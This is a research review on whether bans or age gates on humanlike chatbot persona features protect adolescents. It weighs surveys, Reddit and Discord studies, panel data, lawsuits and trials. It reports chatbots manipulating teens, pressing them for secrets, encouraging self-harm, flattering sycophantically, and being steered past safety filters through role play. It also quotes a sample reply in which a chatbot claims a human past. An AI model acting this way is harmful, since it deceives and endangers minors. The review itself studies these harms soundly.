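# Regulating humanlike persona features in conversational AI: the evidence on adolescent attachment, design cues, feature bans and age gating

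## What humanlike persona features are and how they might cause harm

A persona feature is a design choice that makes a chatbot seem like a person. Examples include a name, a voice, expressed emotion, memory of the user and claims to have feelings. Companies put these features into companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship, and into general-purpose assistants, which handle tasks like homework and search but which some people also use for company. Adolescents use both. Some lawmakers have responded by banning particular features, others by keeping minors out of the products. Both groups assume that the features affect young users, and that assumption has several parts, each of which could be false.

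*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) shows what a persona adds by comparing two replies to the same message, taken from a workshop for AI companies, child-safety groups and academics. In the message, a teenager describes a fight with a best friend who gets jealous of other friends. The plain reply advises talking when both are calm, suggests some words to use, recommends a clear boundary if the jealousy continues, and ends by suggesting a trusted adult. The humanlike reply gives the same advice about calm and boundaries and suggests the same words, but it opens with "I'm really sorry, that hurts", goes on to "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age", adds "I'm here with you", and ends with "Tell me what she said next and we'll plan what you send".

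The apology expresses an emotion. The line about jealousy implies that the chatbot was once a teenager and has felt jealous itself. "I'm here with you" claims a relationship, and "we'll plan" presents the user and the software as a team and invites her to come back and report. In the plain reply, the chatbot never calls itself "I", and the word appears only in what the teenager might say to her friend. The workshop meant to hold the advice constant and vary only the style, but the humanlike reply also leaves out the trusted adult. Someone who finds that reply riskier may be reacting to this omission rather than to the warmth. Anyone who tries to isolate the effect of a persona faces the same difficulty.

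### Four groups of features

Identity cues, such as a name, a face or avatar, a voice, a backstory or the word "I", make the chatbot resemble a person. A second group is expressed emotion and claimed feelings, from a mild "I'm sorry" to "I missed you". A third is memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, so the chatbot can, for example, ask a week later how things went with the jealous friend. The last group is claims to a relationship, in which the chatbot presents itself as a friend or partner, promises to be there, or suggests that nobody else understands the user so well. One sentence can belong to several groups, as the invented memory of teenage jealousy does.

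*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, groups these features differently. It lists names, avatars and voices, along with memory, emotional mirroring and validation, personalisation, and relational framing. Personalisation fits under memory because it mostly depends on stored information about the user. Validation fits less well as a persona feature, because a chatbot can agree with everything a user says in a flat tone, without having a name or expressing feelings. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A rule aimed at persona features could fail to address it.

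The features also sit in different parts of the product. A company builds names, avatars and memory stores around a language model and can switch them off. Warm language comes largely from training. Li and colleagues explain that developers use people's ratings of replies to tune models to be helpful and polite, which can strengthen supportive and deferential language. Emotional tone is therefore a matter of degree, which makes it harder to remove or to define in a statute.

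### Anthropomorphism, parasocial relationships and attachment

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, thoughts or intentions, to something that is not human. An anthropomorphic cue is a signal in a system's design or output that prompts people to do this. People often use one word for both the design and the reaction, but Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue for keeping them separate. A designer may or may not intend a machine to be humanlike, and people may or may not see it as humanlike, which gives four combinations. Design and reaction differ in two of these, when people see intentions and moods in a machine that nobody designed to resemble a person, or when they don't see a machine as humanlike even though it was designed to be.

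Both mismatches matter for regulation. If people anthropomorphise without much prompting, removing a feature leaves part of the effect in place. Removing a feature that doesn't lead people to anthropomorphise changes nothing. Phillips and de Visser write about robots, whose eyes and limbs have no counterpart in a text chatbot. The point may apply even more strongly to chatbots, though, because a chatbot without a name or face still holds a conversation, which Neugnot-Cerioli treats as a reliable trigger for anthropomorphism.

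Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in a 1956 essay on radio, television and film, before chatbots existed. They observed that these media give audiences the illusion of meeting a performer in person, and called this "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" para-social (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, 'stans', and 'try guys'*). Hosts of personality programmes worked hard to create an impression of intimacy, but although a viewer could respond to the host, the host could not respond to that particular viewer. Hippel (2003), in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, identifies this lack of reciprocity as the decisive difference from ordinary social contact. Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction from parasocial relationships, which last beyond the programme, according to *Construct validation and measurement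 invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media*.

Unlike a television host, a chatbot responds at once to what the user has just typed. Lopez and Taylor (2026), in *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?*, place such exchanges between the social and the parasocial. Their paper is about Character.ai, a service whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities. They argue that the fan has a real exchange with the software, but the tie to the imitated figure stays one-sided because that figure takes no part. This account fits a chatbot that plays a film character well, but it fits less well for a companion with an invented personality, which imitates no absent figure. In that case, the relationship is one-sided because the software does not return the bond as a person would. The term "parasocial" therefore now covers a felt relationship with a media figure, a character or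 a machine that does not return it in that way. These relationships can involve rather different experiences, since a television viewer who speaks to the screen gets no reply, while a chatbot user does get one and may see nothing in the exchange to remind her that the relationship is one-sided.

In this field, attachment means an emotional bond with a chatbot. Researchers usually measure it by asking about closeness, reliance, self-disclosure (how much users tell the chatbot about themselves) or distress at separation. Developmental psychologists use the word more narrowly, for the bond between a child and a caregiver who offers safety, and it is disputed whether a bond with software is the same kind of thing. Emotional dependence is stronger than attachment. It means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that is hard to reduce or that displaces other support. A fifteen-year-old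 may be fond of a chatbot, and miss it when the service is down, without being dependent on it. Questionnaires that mix questions about fondness and loss of control blur this distinction, which matters a good deal for policy.

### When people anthropomorphise, and why adolescents might do it more

The most cited account of when people see a mind in a thing is a psychology paper, *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), which names three determinants. The first is knowledge. People start from what they know best, being human, to understand an unfamiliar agent, and they do so more when that knowledge comes easily to mind and seems to fit. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review about children and voice assistants, divides this knowledge into what people know from their own inner experience and what they know about humans in general. A chatbot that writes "I was worried about you"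 calls up both. The second determinant is the wish to explain and predict. A user who cannot see why a chatbot's tone has changed may conclude that it is annoyed, because annoyance gives her a usable explanation. The third is the desire for social contact, which makes lonely people quicker to find company in a machine.

On this account, a chatbot will seem more human to some people than to others, and more human to the same person when they feel lonelier. This also suggests that design rules have limits, because removing a humanlike cue gives users less reason to apply what they know about people to the chatbot but doesn't make them less lonely.

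Concern about adolescents in particular rests mainly on their desire for contact. Neugnot-Cerioli, who covers ages 13 to 18, draws on developmental research that describes teenagers turning from caregivers towards peers and becoming more sensitive to approval and belonging while their impulse control is still maturing. One-sided bonds are also ordinary at this age. In *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships in Early Adolescence*, Gleason, Theran and Newberg (2017) asked 151 adolescents, aged 14.8 on average, about a favourite celebrity, and 61.1% thought of that person as a relationship partner of some kind. The researchers suggest that such ties may help young people form an identity and become more independent, so a parasocial bond is not in itself a sign of trouble.

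The knowledge determinant, however, suggests that a fourteen-year-old should be less inclined than a five-year-old to take a machine for a person, because the fourteen-year-old knows far more about machines. Neugnot-Cerioli's answer is that many teenagers know the chatbot is not a person but still feel that it is someone. That is plausible, but it is also true of plenty of adults. Gleason and colleagues surveyed only early adolescents, and asked about celebrities rather than chatbots, so their survey cannot show whether the tendency is stronger at 14 than at 30. The claim that early adolescence raises it is a reasonable inference from what psychologists know about the age group, but it still needs to be tested directly with chatbots.

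### The causal chain behind regulation

Any rule on persona features assumes that a feature makes the chatbot seem more human, that users become more attached to a chatbot that seems more human, that attachment harms some of them, and that the rule will reduce this harm by reducing exposure to the feature or the product. Li and colleagues describe a similar pathway, which they call plausible, from capable models through design cues to self-disclosure and reliance, and then to outcomes. These outcomes include benefits, such as feeling supported or less lonely, as well as dependency, displaced human contact, manipulation and loss of privacy.

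Neugnot-Cerioli argues that chatbots could harm adolescents by replacing time with peers. Teenagers learn to get on with others partly by adjusting when a friend takes offence, a joke fails or an expectation proves wrong. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agreeable provides company without those corrections, so a teenager who uses it in place of peers gets less practice at repairing a quarrel or changing her mind. The same chatbot might help a socially anxious teenager rehearse a difficult conversation and then go and have it. The harm therefore depends on what the chatbot replaces, which may differ between two users with identical attachment scores. Neugnot-Cerioli bases her argument on developmental research and expert consultation, and says explicitly that it does not establish long-term effects.

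Even if every step in this chain holds, the total effect can be small. Suppose, for illustration, that a feature raises perceived humanness by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived humanness raises attachment by 0.3, and each standard deviation of attachment raises harm by 0.2. The feature then raises harm by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.03 standard deviations, too little to notice in most individuals. A small average effect can still include a serious effect on a few vulnerable users. Features can also cause harm without attachment, as when a chatbot's stored memory exposes private information. Attachment may in turn increase perceived humanness, since someone already fond of a chatbot has reason to see it as more humanlike.

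One of the two main ways lawmakers can intervene is a feature-level ban, which forbids particular persona features, for minors or for everyone, while leaving the chatbot available. Such a ban might require a company to stop its chatbot from telling a fifteen-year-old that it loves her, but the chatbot could still help her with algebra.

Age gating restricts a product or function to people who pass an age check. These checks, known as age assurance, range from asking users to type in their birth date, to estimating age from their face or behaviour, to checking identity documents.

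### What kind of study can test each link

The link from feature to perceived humanness is the easiest to test. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that differ in one feature, then ask how human it seemed. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between their answers comes from the feature. A trial cannot show whether the result holds for other people, for other products or over longer periods, when users may tire of a voice they liked at first.

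The middle of the chain, from perceived humanness to attachment, is harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign either one. A trial can show that a feature raises both without showing that one caused the other. The step from attachment to harm has the same problem and an ethical one as well, since no review board would let researchers try to make thirteen-year-olds dependent on a chatbot. Researchers can instead randomly assign existing users to a plainer version or to less use, but even these trials would miss rare harms. If a chatbot contributed to one serious crisis a year among every 10,000 users, the expected number of cases in a year-long trial with 2,000 participants would be 0.2.

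Much of the research on attachment and harm therefore relies on surveys and panel studies. In a survey, researchers question many people once. They can estimate how common attachment is and whether attached users are lonelier, but not whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people sought out the chatbot. In a panel study, researchers question the same people several times, so they can see whether the loneliness or the attachment came first. They still cannot rule out a third cause, such as a family break-up that leads a teenager to turn to the chatbot in March and become depressed by June.

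Natural experiments can test whether a rule reduces exposure and whether harm then falls. Researchers compare affected and unaffected users after a change they did not make, such as a law taking effect in one state but not its neighbour, or a company removing a feature on a known date. These studies capture real behaviour at full scale, including evasion if someone also measures use of rival products. They rarely isolate the effect of one feature, because companies tend to change several things at once, and they need usage data that outside researchers struggle to get, as Neugnot-Cerioli notes.

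Two further problems affect all four designs. Companies revise their models so often that a system can change while a study is still collecting data, and the results then describe a product that no longer exists. Evidence about one kind of chatbot also applies poorly to other kinds. Li and colleagues grade therapy chatbots separately from companions because even a well-run trial of a structured programme for depression doesn't test an open-ended companion that calls itself a friend.

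## What studies of adolescents show about attachment and harm

### How many adolescents use chatbots for company

Most US teenagers have used a chatbot, but far fewer say they have used one for casual conversation or emotional support. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Of the 1,458 teenagers surveyed, 64% had used a chatbot for some purpose, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*.

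Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support seems to be growing. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationwide. The figure was 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). About as many people in the later survey (19.8%) said they had received counselling from a mental health professional. Most of the chatbot users (63.3%) had told nobody, so a survey of parents would miss much of this use. The 19.2% is probably too high for younger adolescents, because the odds of use were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14.

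Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a lower figure for US teenagers from the Rithm Project. OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) cites a higher one from Aura, an online safety company that combined device data from 3,000 teenagers with surveys of families. The highest shares come from Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin's national survey of 3,466 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, described in Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*.

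| Source | Group behind the percentage | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Hopelab, citing the Rithm Project | US teenagers | Personal and relational support | 18% |
| McBain and colleagues | US, 12 to 21 | Mental health advice | 19.2% |
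| Gault, citing Gallup | 16 countries, 15 to 22 | Use as a companion | 33% |
| OPB, citing Aura | Adolescents who use chatbots | Companionship | 42% |
| Florida Atlantic University | US chatbot users, 13 to 17 | Emotional or mental health support | 49.2% |
| Florida Atlantic University | US chatbot users, 13 to 17 | Friendship | 60.1% |

The estimates differ partly because they use different denominators. The percentages from Aura and from Hinduja and Patchin are of chatbot users, while Pew's are of all teenagers. In Hinduja and Patchin's sample, 60.2% had used a chatbot at least once or twice, so 49.2% of users is about 30% of all teenagers in the sample, which is still more than twice Pew's 12%.

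Wording probably explains some of the remaining gap. Gault's article describes Gallup's 33% both as young people who "had an AI companion" and as young people who used AI as a companion. A boy who once told ChatGPT about a bad day has used it for company but would be unlikely to say he has a companion. Researchers can also count by product, so that anyone who opens Character.AI or Replika is a companion user, even if they only ask a character for one joke. Drexel University (2026) estimates that more than half of US teenagers regularly use companion chatbots, and names Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid as examples. That figure is hard to accept if it refers to specialised companion products, because ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot in Pew's sample, used by 59% of teenagers, followed by Gemini at 23%. Much of the support-seeking therefore probably takes place on general-purpose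 assistants, which a law limited to products sold as companions would not cover.

None of these figures measures attachment. Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs (2025), in *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, surveyed 303 Belgian adolescents in 2023 about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. About 70% had sent it a message. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), these users' average rating was 2.04 for how often they felt positive emotions after chatting and 1.58 for negative emotions. Younger adolescents reported more positive emotions than older ones, but the chatbot seems to have been a mild experience for most of the sample. Similarly, in most countries in Gallup's survey, young people were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or a low one.

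### The harms teenagers report

Hinduja and Patchin asked teenagers about 13 types of harmful or unsafe interaction with chatbots, and 47.1% reported at least one. Requests for personal information that made the teenager uncomfortable were the most common, at 32.3%. About 23% felt manipulated or pressured, and 17% said a chatbot had shared false information about them. Between 13% and 19% said a chatbot had encouraged behaviour with serious consequences, including illegal acts, risky activities and self-harm.

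In its press release, Florida Atlantic University gives the 47.1% as a share of "users" in one place and of "the teens surveyed" in another. About 2,090 of the 3,466 teenagers had used a chatbot. If 47.1% of those users reported a harm, they number about 980, or 28% of the whole sample. If 47.1% of the whole sample did, then about 78% of users must have reported one, since teenagers who had never used a chatbot had no interactions to report. The first reading is more likely to be right, because Hinduja refers to "nearly half of young users" and Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, also treats the figures as shares of users.

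A total built from 13 items gives one false statement about a teenager the same weight as encouragement to self-harm, and it leaves out how often either happened. It also grows with the length of the list. If 3% of users ticked each item by mistake, independently of the others, about a third would have reported at least one harm. Real mistakes cluster among careless respondents, so the inflation would be smaller, but the individual categories are still more informative than the total. Researchers can check self-reports against what teenagers type, as *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* does with keystrokes from chatbot apps. However, keystrokes capture only the teenager's side of the conversation, and most of the harms Hinduja and Patchin list are things the chatbot did.

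Thirteen-year-olds reported several problems at higher rates than older teenagers, including requests for personal information, pressure to reveal secrets, and encouragement of illegal or risky behaviour and self-harm. They were about as likely as older teenagers to use chatbots. They may have reported more problems because they use different products, test the chatbot's limits more, or feel pressured by questions that would not bother a 17-year-old. They may also fill in questionnaires less carefully. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, and setting a higher legal age limit because of this result would mean assuming that the extra harm is real.

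Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls and were more likely to report every motive for use, including emotional support. In contrast, McBain and colleagues found that the odds of use for mental health advice were about twice as high for females as for males (odds ratio 2.10). The two surveys probably measured different kinds of use, which is another reason not to treat their percentages as estimates of the same quantity.

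### Persona features and harmful content

Hinduja and Patchin's categories describe what happened to the teenager but don't identify which part of the product caused it. Feeling manipulated and being pressured to share secrets are the most closely related to persona features, because a plea for a secret has more force when it seems to come from a friend. Requests for personal information are harder to classify, since a companion may ask where a user goes to school as small talk, while a plain assistant may ask to find a bus route. A chatbot with no name or expressed feelings can produce false information about a user just as easily as a companion can.

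Chatbots encourage dangerous behaviour mostly because their content safeguards fail. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the profile of a fictional 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time. But in other tests in the review, most chatbots offered crisis resources when researchers wrote as distressed teenagers, and newer models responded better than older ones to explicit statements about suicide. Banning chatbots from claiming to have feelings would not fix these safeguard failures, which depend on whether the model detects a dangerous request and how it responds.

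The two kinds of cause overlap in role play. A teenager who asks for a violent story gives the chatbot a role, and playing it may lead the chatbot to write things it would otherwise refuse. Gallagher warns parents that teenagers can use such scenarios to get past safety filters. Aura's chief medical officer, Scott Kollins, told OPB that the company had seen role play about hurting and torturing people. Sycophancy can have a similar effect without role play, so a rule about personas would address only part of the problem.

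### Teenagers' own accounts of companionship and overreliance

Posts on public forums give more detail than survey answers about what attachment to a chatbot is like. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They searched for keywords, used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, and ended up with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. They then grouped the quotations into 53 topics.

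Users described comfort, recognition, a place to try out identities and a way to rehearse difficult social situations. They also described attachment they considered a problem, chatbots that replaced friends, and trouble at school. Many of these accounts involve the same chatbot features. For example, memory made the relationship seem to have a history, and a service interruption could then upset a user. Users could feel guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards the chatbot even when they knew it was artificial.

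Namvarpour and colleagues trace the feeling of a two-way relationship to three properties of the chatbot. Its replies fit what the user has just said, its conversations continue over time, and it seems like someone with a point of view. Lawmakers could restrict memory, which supports continuity, as well as names and claimed feelings, which make the chatbot seem like someone. But a feature ban can only do so much, because a chatbot can't function without replies that fit what the user says.

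The study is a poor guide to how common these experiences are. The keyword search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the instructions for choosing quotations gave high priority to dependence and difficulty stopping. A teenager who enjoyed a chatbot for a month and then lost interest had little reason to post, and such a post was unlikely to be selected. Nobody verified the posters' ages. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teen-relevant were labelled correctly, but it missed roughly a quarter of the teen-relevant posts. It relied on clues like parents, teachers and exams, so it would tend to miss teenagers who wrote about none of these.

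*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied a different group of users and gives a more positive picture. The researchers analysed messages from 4,172 users of Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, and 61.9% were female or non-binary. The study sorted what these users wanted into three groups: restoration (managing emotions), exploration (creative experiment) and transformation (working on who they are). The characters included a Soother who comforts, but also a Narrator and a Trickster, so much of the activity was closer to games and fiction than to friendship.

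This sample leans the other way, toward satisfied users, because people who join a company's official server tend to like the product. A teenager whose parents had deleted the app after a bad experience would probably not be there. Blake and colleagues do not present their subjects as typical. They call them lead users, whose habits other young people may later adopt. They also argue that researchers sometimes mistake play for harm, for instance by reading distress into a teenager's joke. That criticism applies to any study that judges harm from text alone, including the Reddit study.

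Feature bans are harder to design when users supply much of the persona themselves. Most of the Discord users (59%) had made their own characters, which on Character.AI means writing a name, a description and a greeting that the language model then follows. A rule that forbids a company to give its chatbot a backstory would need to specify what happens when a 15-year-old writes one. Banning user-written backstories too would end the storytelling that many of these users came for. Character.AI has since barred minors from open-ended conversations.

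### Whether distress or dependence comes first

In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. The researchers cautioned that this does not show which came first, and the same limit applies to most of the research on adolescents. The correlations are also often small. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, surveyed 1,589 Chinese students with an average age of 14.6. Emotional dependence on AI correlated with anxiety at 0.166 and with emotional abuse or neglect at home at 0.214. Squaring these figures shows that anxiety accounts for about 3% of the variation in dependence, and abuse or neglect for about 5%.

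*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on whether AI dependence comes before or after depression and anxiety. The researchers gave paper questionnaires to Chinese students in the spring and autumn terms of 2022, and analysed answers from the 3,843 who took part both times, whose average age was 13.2. They measured depression and anxiety with standard scales, and AI dependence with five items adapted from smartphone addiction scales, such as having tried and failed to spend less time on AI.

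Their cross-lagged panel model predicts each student's dependence in the autumn from that student's dependence and depression in the spring. It also predicts autumn depression from the same two spring measures. The coefficient linking spring depression to autumn dependence is positive if depressed students end up more dependent than other students who started at the same level of dependence.

| Predictor in spring | Outcome in autumn | Standardised coefficient | p-value |
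|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 | below 0.001 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 | below 0.001 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 | 0.188 |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 | 0.191 |

Students whose depression scores were one standard deviation higher in spring scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on AI dependence in autumn, after adjusting for their dependence in spring. Dependence in spring barely predicted later depression or anxiety. The p-value for depression implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.045, so a small harmful effect is possible, but a large average effect over these few months is unlikely. Distressed students were more inclined to use AI to escape problems or to avoid being alone, and students with those motives became more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or information did not predict later dependence.

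This study tested something rather different from today's chatbots. Its definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri and social robots, and the first wave came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. (The published definition mentions ChatGPT, so it cannot be exactly what students read that spring.) A student who was dependent on a voice assistant in 2022 did not have a companion that remembered her secrets and said it missed her. Two waves also make it hard to separate stable differences between students from changes within one student, and only changes within a student show what happens as she becomes more dependent. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that excessive panic about AI dependence is unnecessary at present was a fair reading of their data in 2022, but it is weak support for the same claim about companion chatbots in 2026.

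A randomised trial provides direct evidence that using AI can make some people lonelier. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people had gone back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). People in the 14-day group also met more people in person.

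The trial was not about adolescents, though, and attachment probably contributed little to the result. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and some wrote that during the break they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. A student who asks a classmate about a maths problem gets some company along with the answer, which she doesn't get from ChatGPT, however impersonal its replies are. If teenagers respond in the same way, part of the social harm of chatbots comes from their usefulness and depends little on persona features such as names or expressed feelings.

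The clinical review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the relationship may run in both directions. Distress can lead adolescents to seek comfort from AI, and heavy reliance may then displace people and make existing problems worse. The review finds that symptoms of depression and anxiety predict later AI use more consistently than AI use predicts later symptoms. However, the longitudinal evidence on adolescents it describes for this finding is Huang and colleagues' study, so the review should not count as independent confirmation. Most of the other studies surveyed adults or university students only once.

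The review is more useful on why people use AI. In one study of young adults, those who used AI for social and emotional support had more depression and anxiety, and those who used it for learning had less. Measuring only total hours of use would hide this difference. Nagata and colleagues therefore suggest that clinicians ask adolescents why they use AI as well as how much. They also report that people who see a chatbot as more humanlike and empathetic tend to be more attached to it and to have more problematic use. Supporters of feature bans would expect this pattern, but attachment could also lead people to see a chatbot as more humanlike.

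### Whether the bonds amount to attachment or addiction

Researchers use the word "dependence" for different things. Huang and colleagues based their questionnaire items on smartphone addiction. Yang and colleagues adapted a scale for emotional dependence on partners, replacing the partner with AI, and state that their scale does not measure addiction. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* uses the term for relying on AI to do schoolwork. A scoping review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, finds similar variety among studies of emotional dependence, one of which applies a theory of romantic love to ChatGPT. A student who has AI write her essays and feels nothing for it could score high on one of these scales and low on another.

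The cut-offs used to define dependence are also a problem. Huang and colleagues classed students as dependent if they averaged above 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), which gave 17.14% in spring and 24.19% in autumn. A student who mildly disagreed with four of the five statements and mildly agreed with the last would average 2.2 and count as dependent. The rise between the two waves may still be real, but the percentages are not rates of a clinical disorder.

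In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with the stricter definitions of attachment and problematic use that psychologists apply to people (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*). An attachment bond has four functions: a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, feels distressed when separated, and relies on them as a secure base from which to explore the world. Problematic use involves losing control, letting the habit crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite real harm. The researchers conclude that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the 12 studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

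The Reddit accounts match some of the four functions. Some users turned to the chatbot for comfort when they were distressed, and grief during an outage resembles distress at separation. Rehearsing a hard conversation with the chatbot before having it with a friend is fairly close to using a secure base. But these examples come from different people, and the definition requires all four functions in one lasting bond.

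Impram and colleagues concluded that evidence of such bonds is missing, which does not prove that they never form. Their set of studies was small and not exhaustive, and it covered robots and scripted programs as well as modern chatbots. They also had to check every source again because the records of their original database search had not survived. The practical consequence for lawmakers is modest. A 14-year-old who stops seeing her friends because of a chatbot has a problem whether or not a psychologist would call it attachment, and a rule can refer to that displacement directly. Rules that rely on terms like "addiction" would need a threshold that researchers have not agreed on.

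### Lawsuits over adolescent deaths

The companion chatbot cases that have drawn the most attention involve deaths. A Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleges that the chatbot formed an obsessive relationship with him and encouraged his suicide, according to Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots*. Blake and colleagues add that he had been playing a character in a role-play with a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the fantasy had grown into conversations about deeply personal matters. Other families then came forward, and a lawyer in the Garcia case was soon representing three families who alleged serious harm to their children, as the Australian Psychological Society's *Experts alarmed over chatbot harm to teens* reports. Character.AI and Google, which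 was also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases, including Garcia's, which means her case ends without a court deciding what caused Sewell's death.

The conversation records in such cases can still show what a chatbot wrote to a particular child and whether the company's safeguards reacted when the child mentioned suicide. They can also prove that a certain kind of failure is possible, even if it is very rare.

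Individual cases cannot show which feature was responsible. In the Florida case, the chatbot combined a famous character's name, a romantic manner, a continuing story and, if the allegations are right, poor crisis safeguards. Nobody can observe how the same boy would have fared with a plainer chatbot, or with the same character and a better response to warning signs. A second lawsuit that Blake and colleagues mention, also over a minor's suicide, concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant that families would not normally think of as a companion. If the claims in both suits are true, this kind of harm can occur without a fictional character.

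Because 64% of US teenagers use chatbots, most adolescents who die by suicide would probably have used one even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. To estimate an effect, researchers would need to compare the chatbot use of adolescents who died by suicide with that of similar adolescents who did not, and account for how distressed both groups were beforehand.

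## Trials that make a chatbot more or less relationship-seeking

Most trials that vary a chatbot's persona change the whole humanlike style at once, including its pronouns and promises of support. They can show whether a warm, personal manner makes people more attached than a plain one, but not which feature is responsible. In the largest study of this kind with adolescents, the participants did not talk to a chatbot.

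### What young adolescents think of two styles of support

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two short transcripts to 284 pairs of US parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. In each transcript, a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot uses a relational style, with first-person warmth, validation and promises of support. It writes "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you" and ends with "I've got your back no matter what happens". The other uses a transparent style, offering support and information while making clear that the system has no feelings. Its first reply includes "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting", and later replies describe what many students worry about and what usually helps a group. Both chatbots encourage the student to raise the problem with the group,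 and the transcripts are similar in length (175 and 179 words).

Adolescents chose the style they preferred for themselves, and parents chose one for their child. Among adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational style and 13.8% the transparent style, compared with 53.4% and 28.8% of parents. The rest liked both equally. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot; 27 adolescents wanted neither. Counting everyone, about 60% of adolescents and half of parents chose the relational style. Parents were more cautious than adolescents, but a law against the relational style would still forbid what many parents preferred.

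The adolescents also rated both chatbots on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
| Humanlikeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.61 | below 0.001 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.082 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.015 |

Adolescents probably found the relational chatbot more helpful than the plainer one, although Kim and colleagues conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that they found the two similarly helpful. The gap in helpfulness is wider than the gap in trust, which was statistically significant. Given the published standard deviations, the standard error of the helpfulness gap is at most about 0.13, so the gap is at least three standard errors from zero. The helpfulness model adjusts for a background characteristic of the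 adolescents, and this adjustment seems to have weakened the comparison. Lawmakers should not assume that a plainer style has no downside for young users.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9), more stress and poorer family relationships (46.6 against 51.9) than those who preferred the transparent style. Their peer relationships were poorer than those of adolescents who liked both styles equally, but not reliably different from those of the transparent group. Kim and colleagues take these results as a sign that relational chatbots appeal especially to vulnerable adolescents. However, the scales have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference population, so the relational group was about as anxious as adolescents in general. The transparent group was less anxious than average, and it contained only about 35 people. The family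 result fits the researchers' interpretation better, although 46.6 is only a third of a standard deviation below average.

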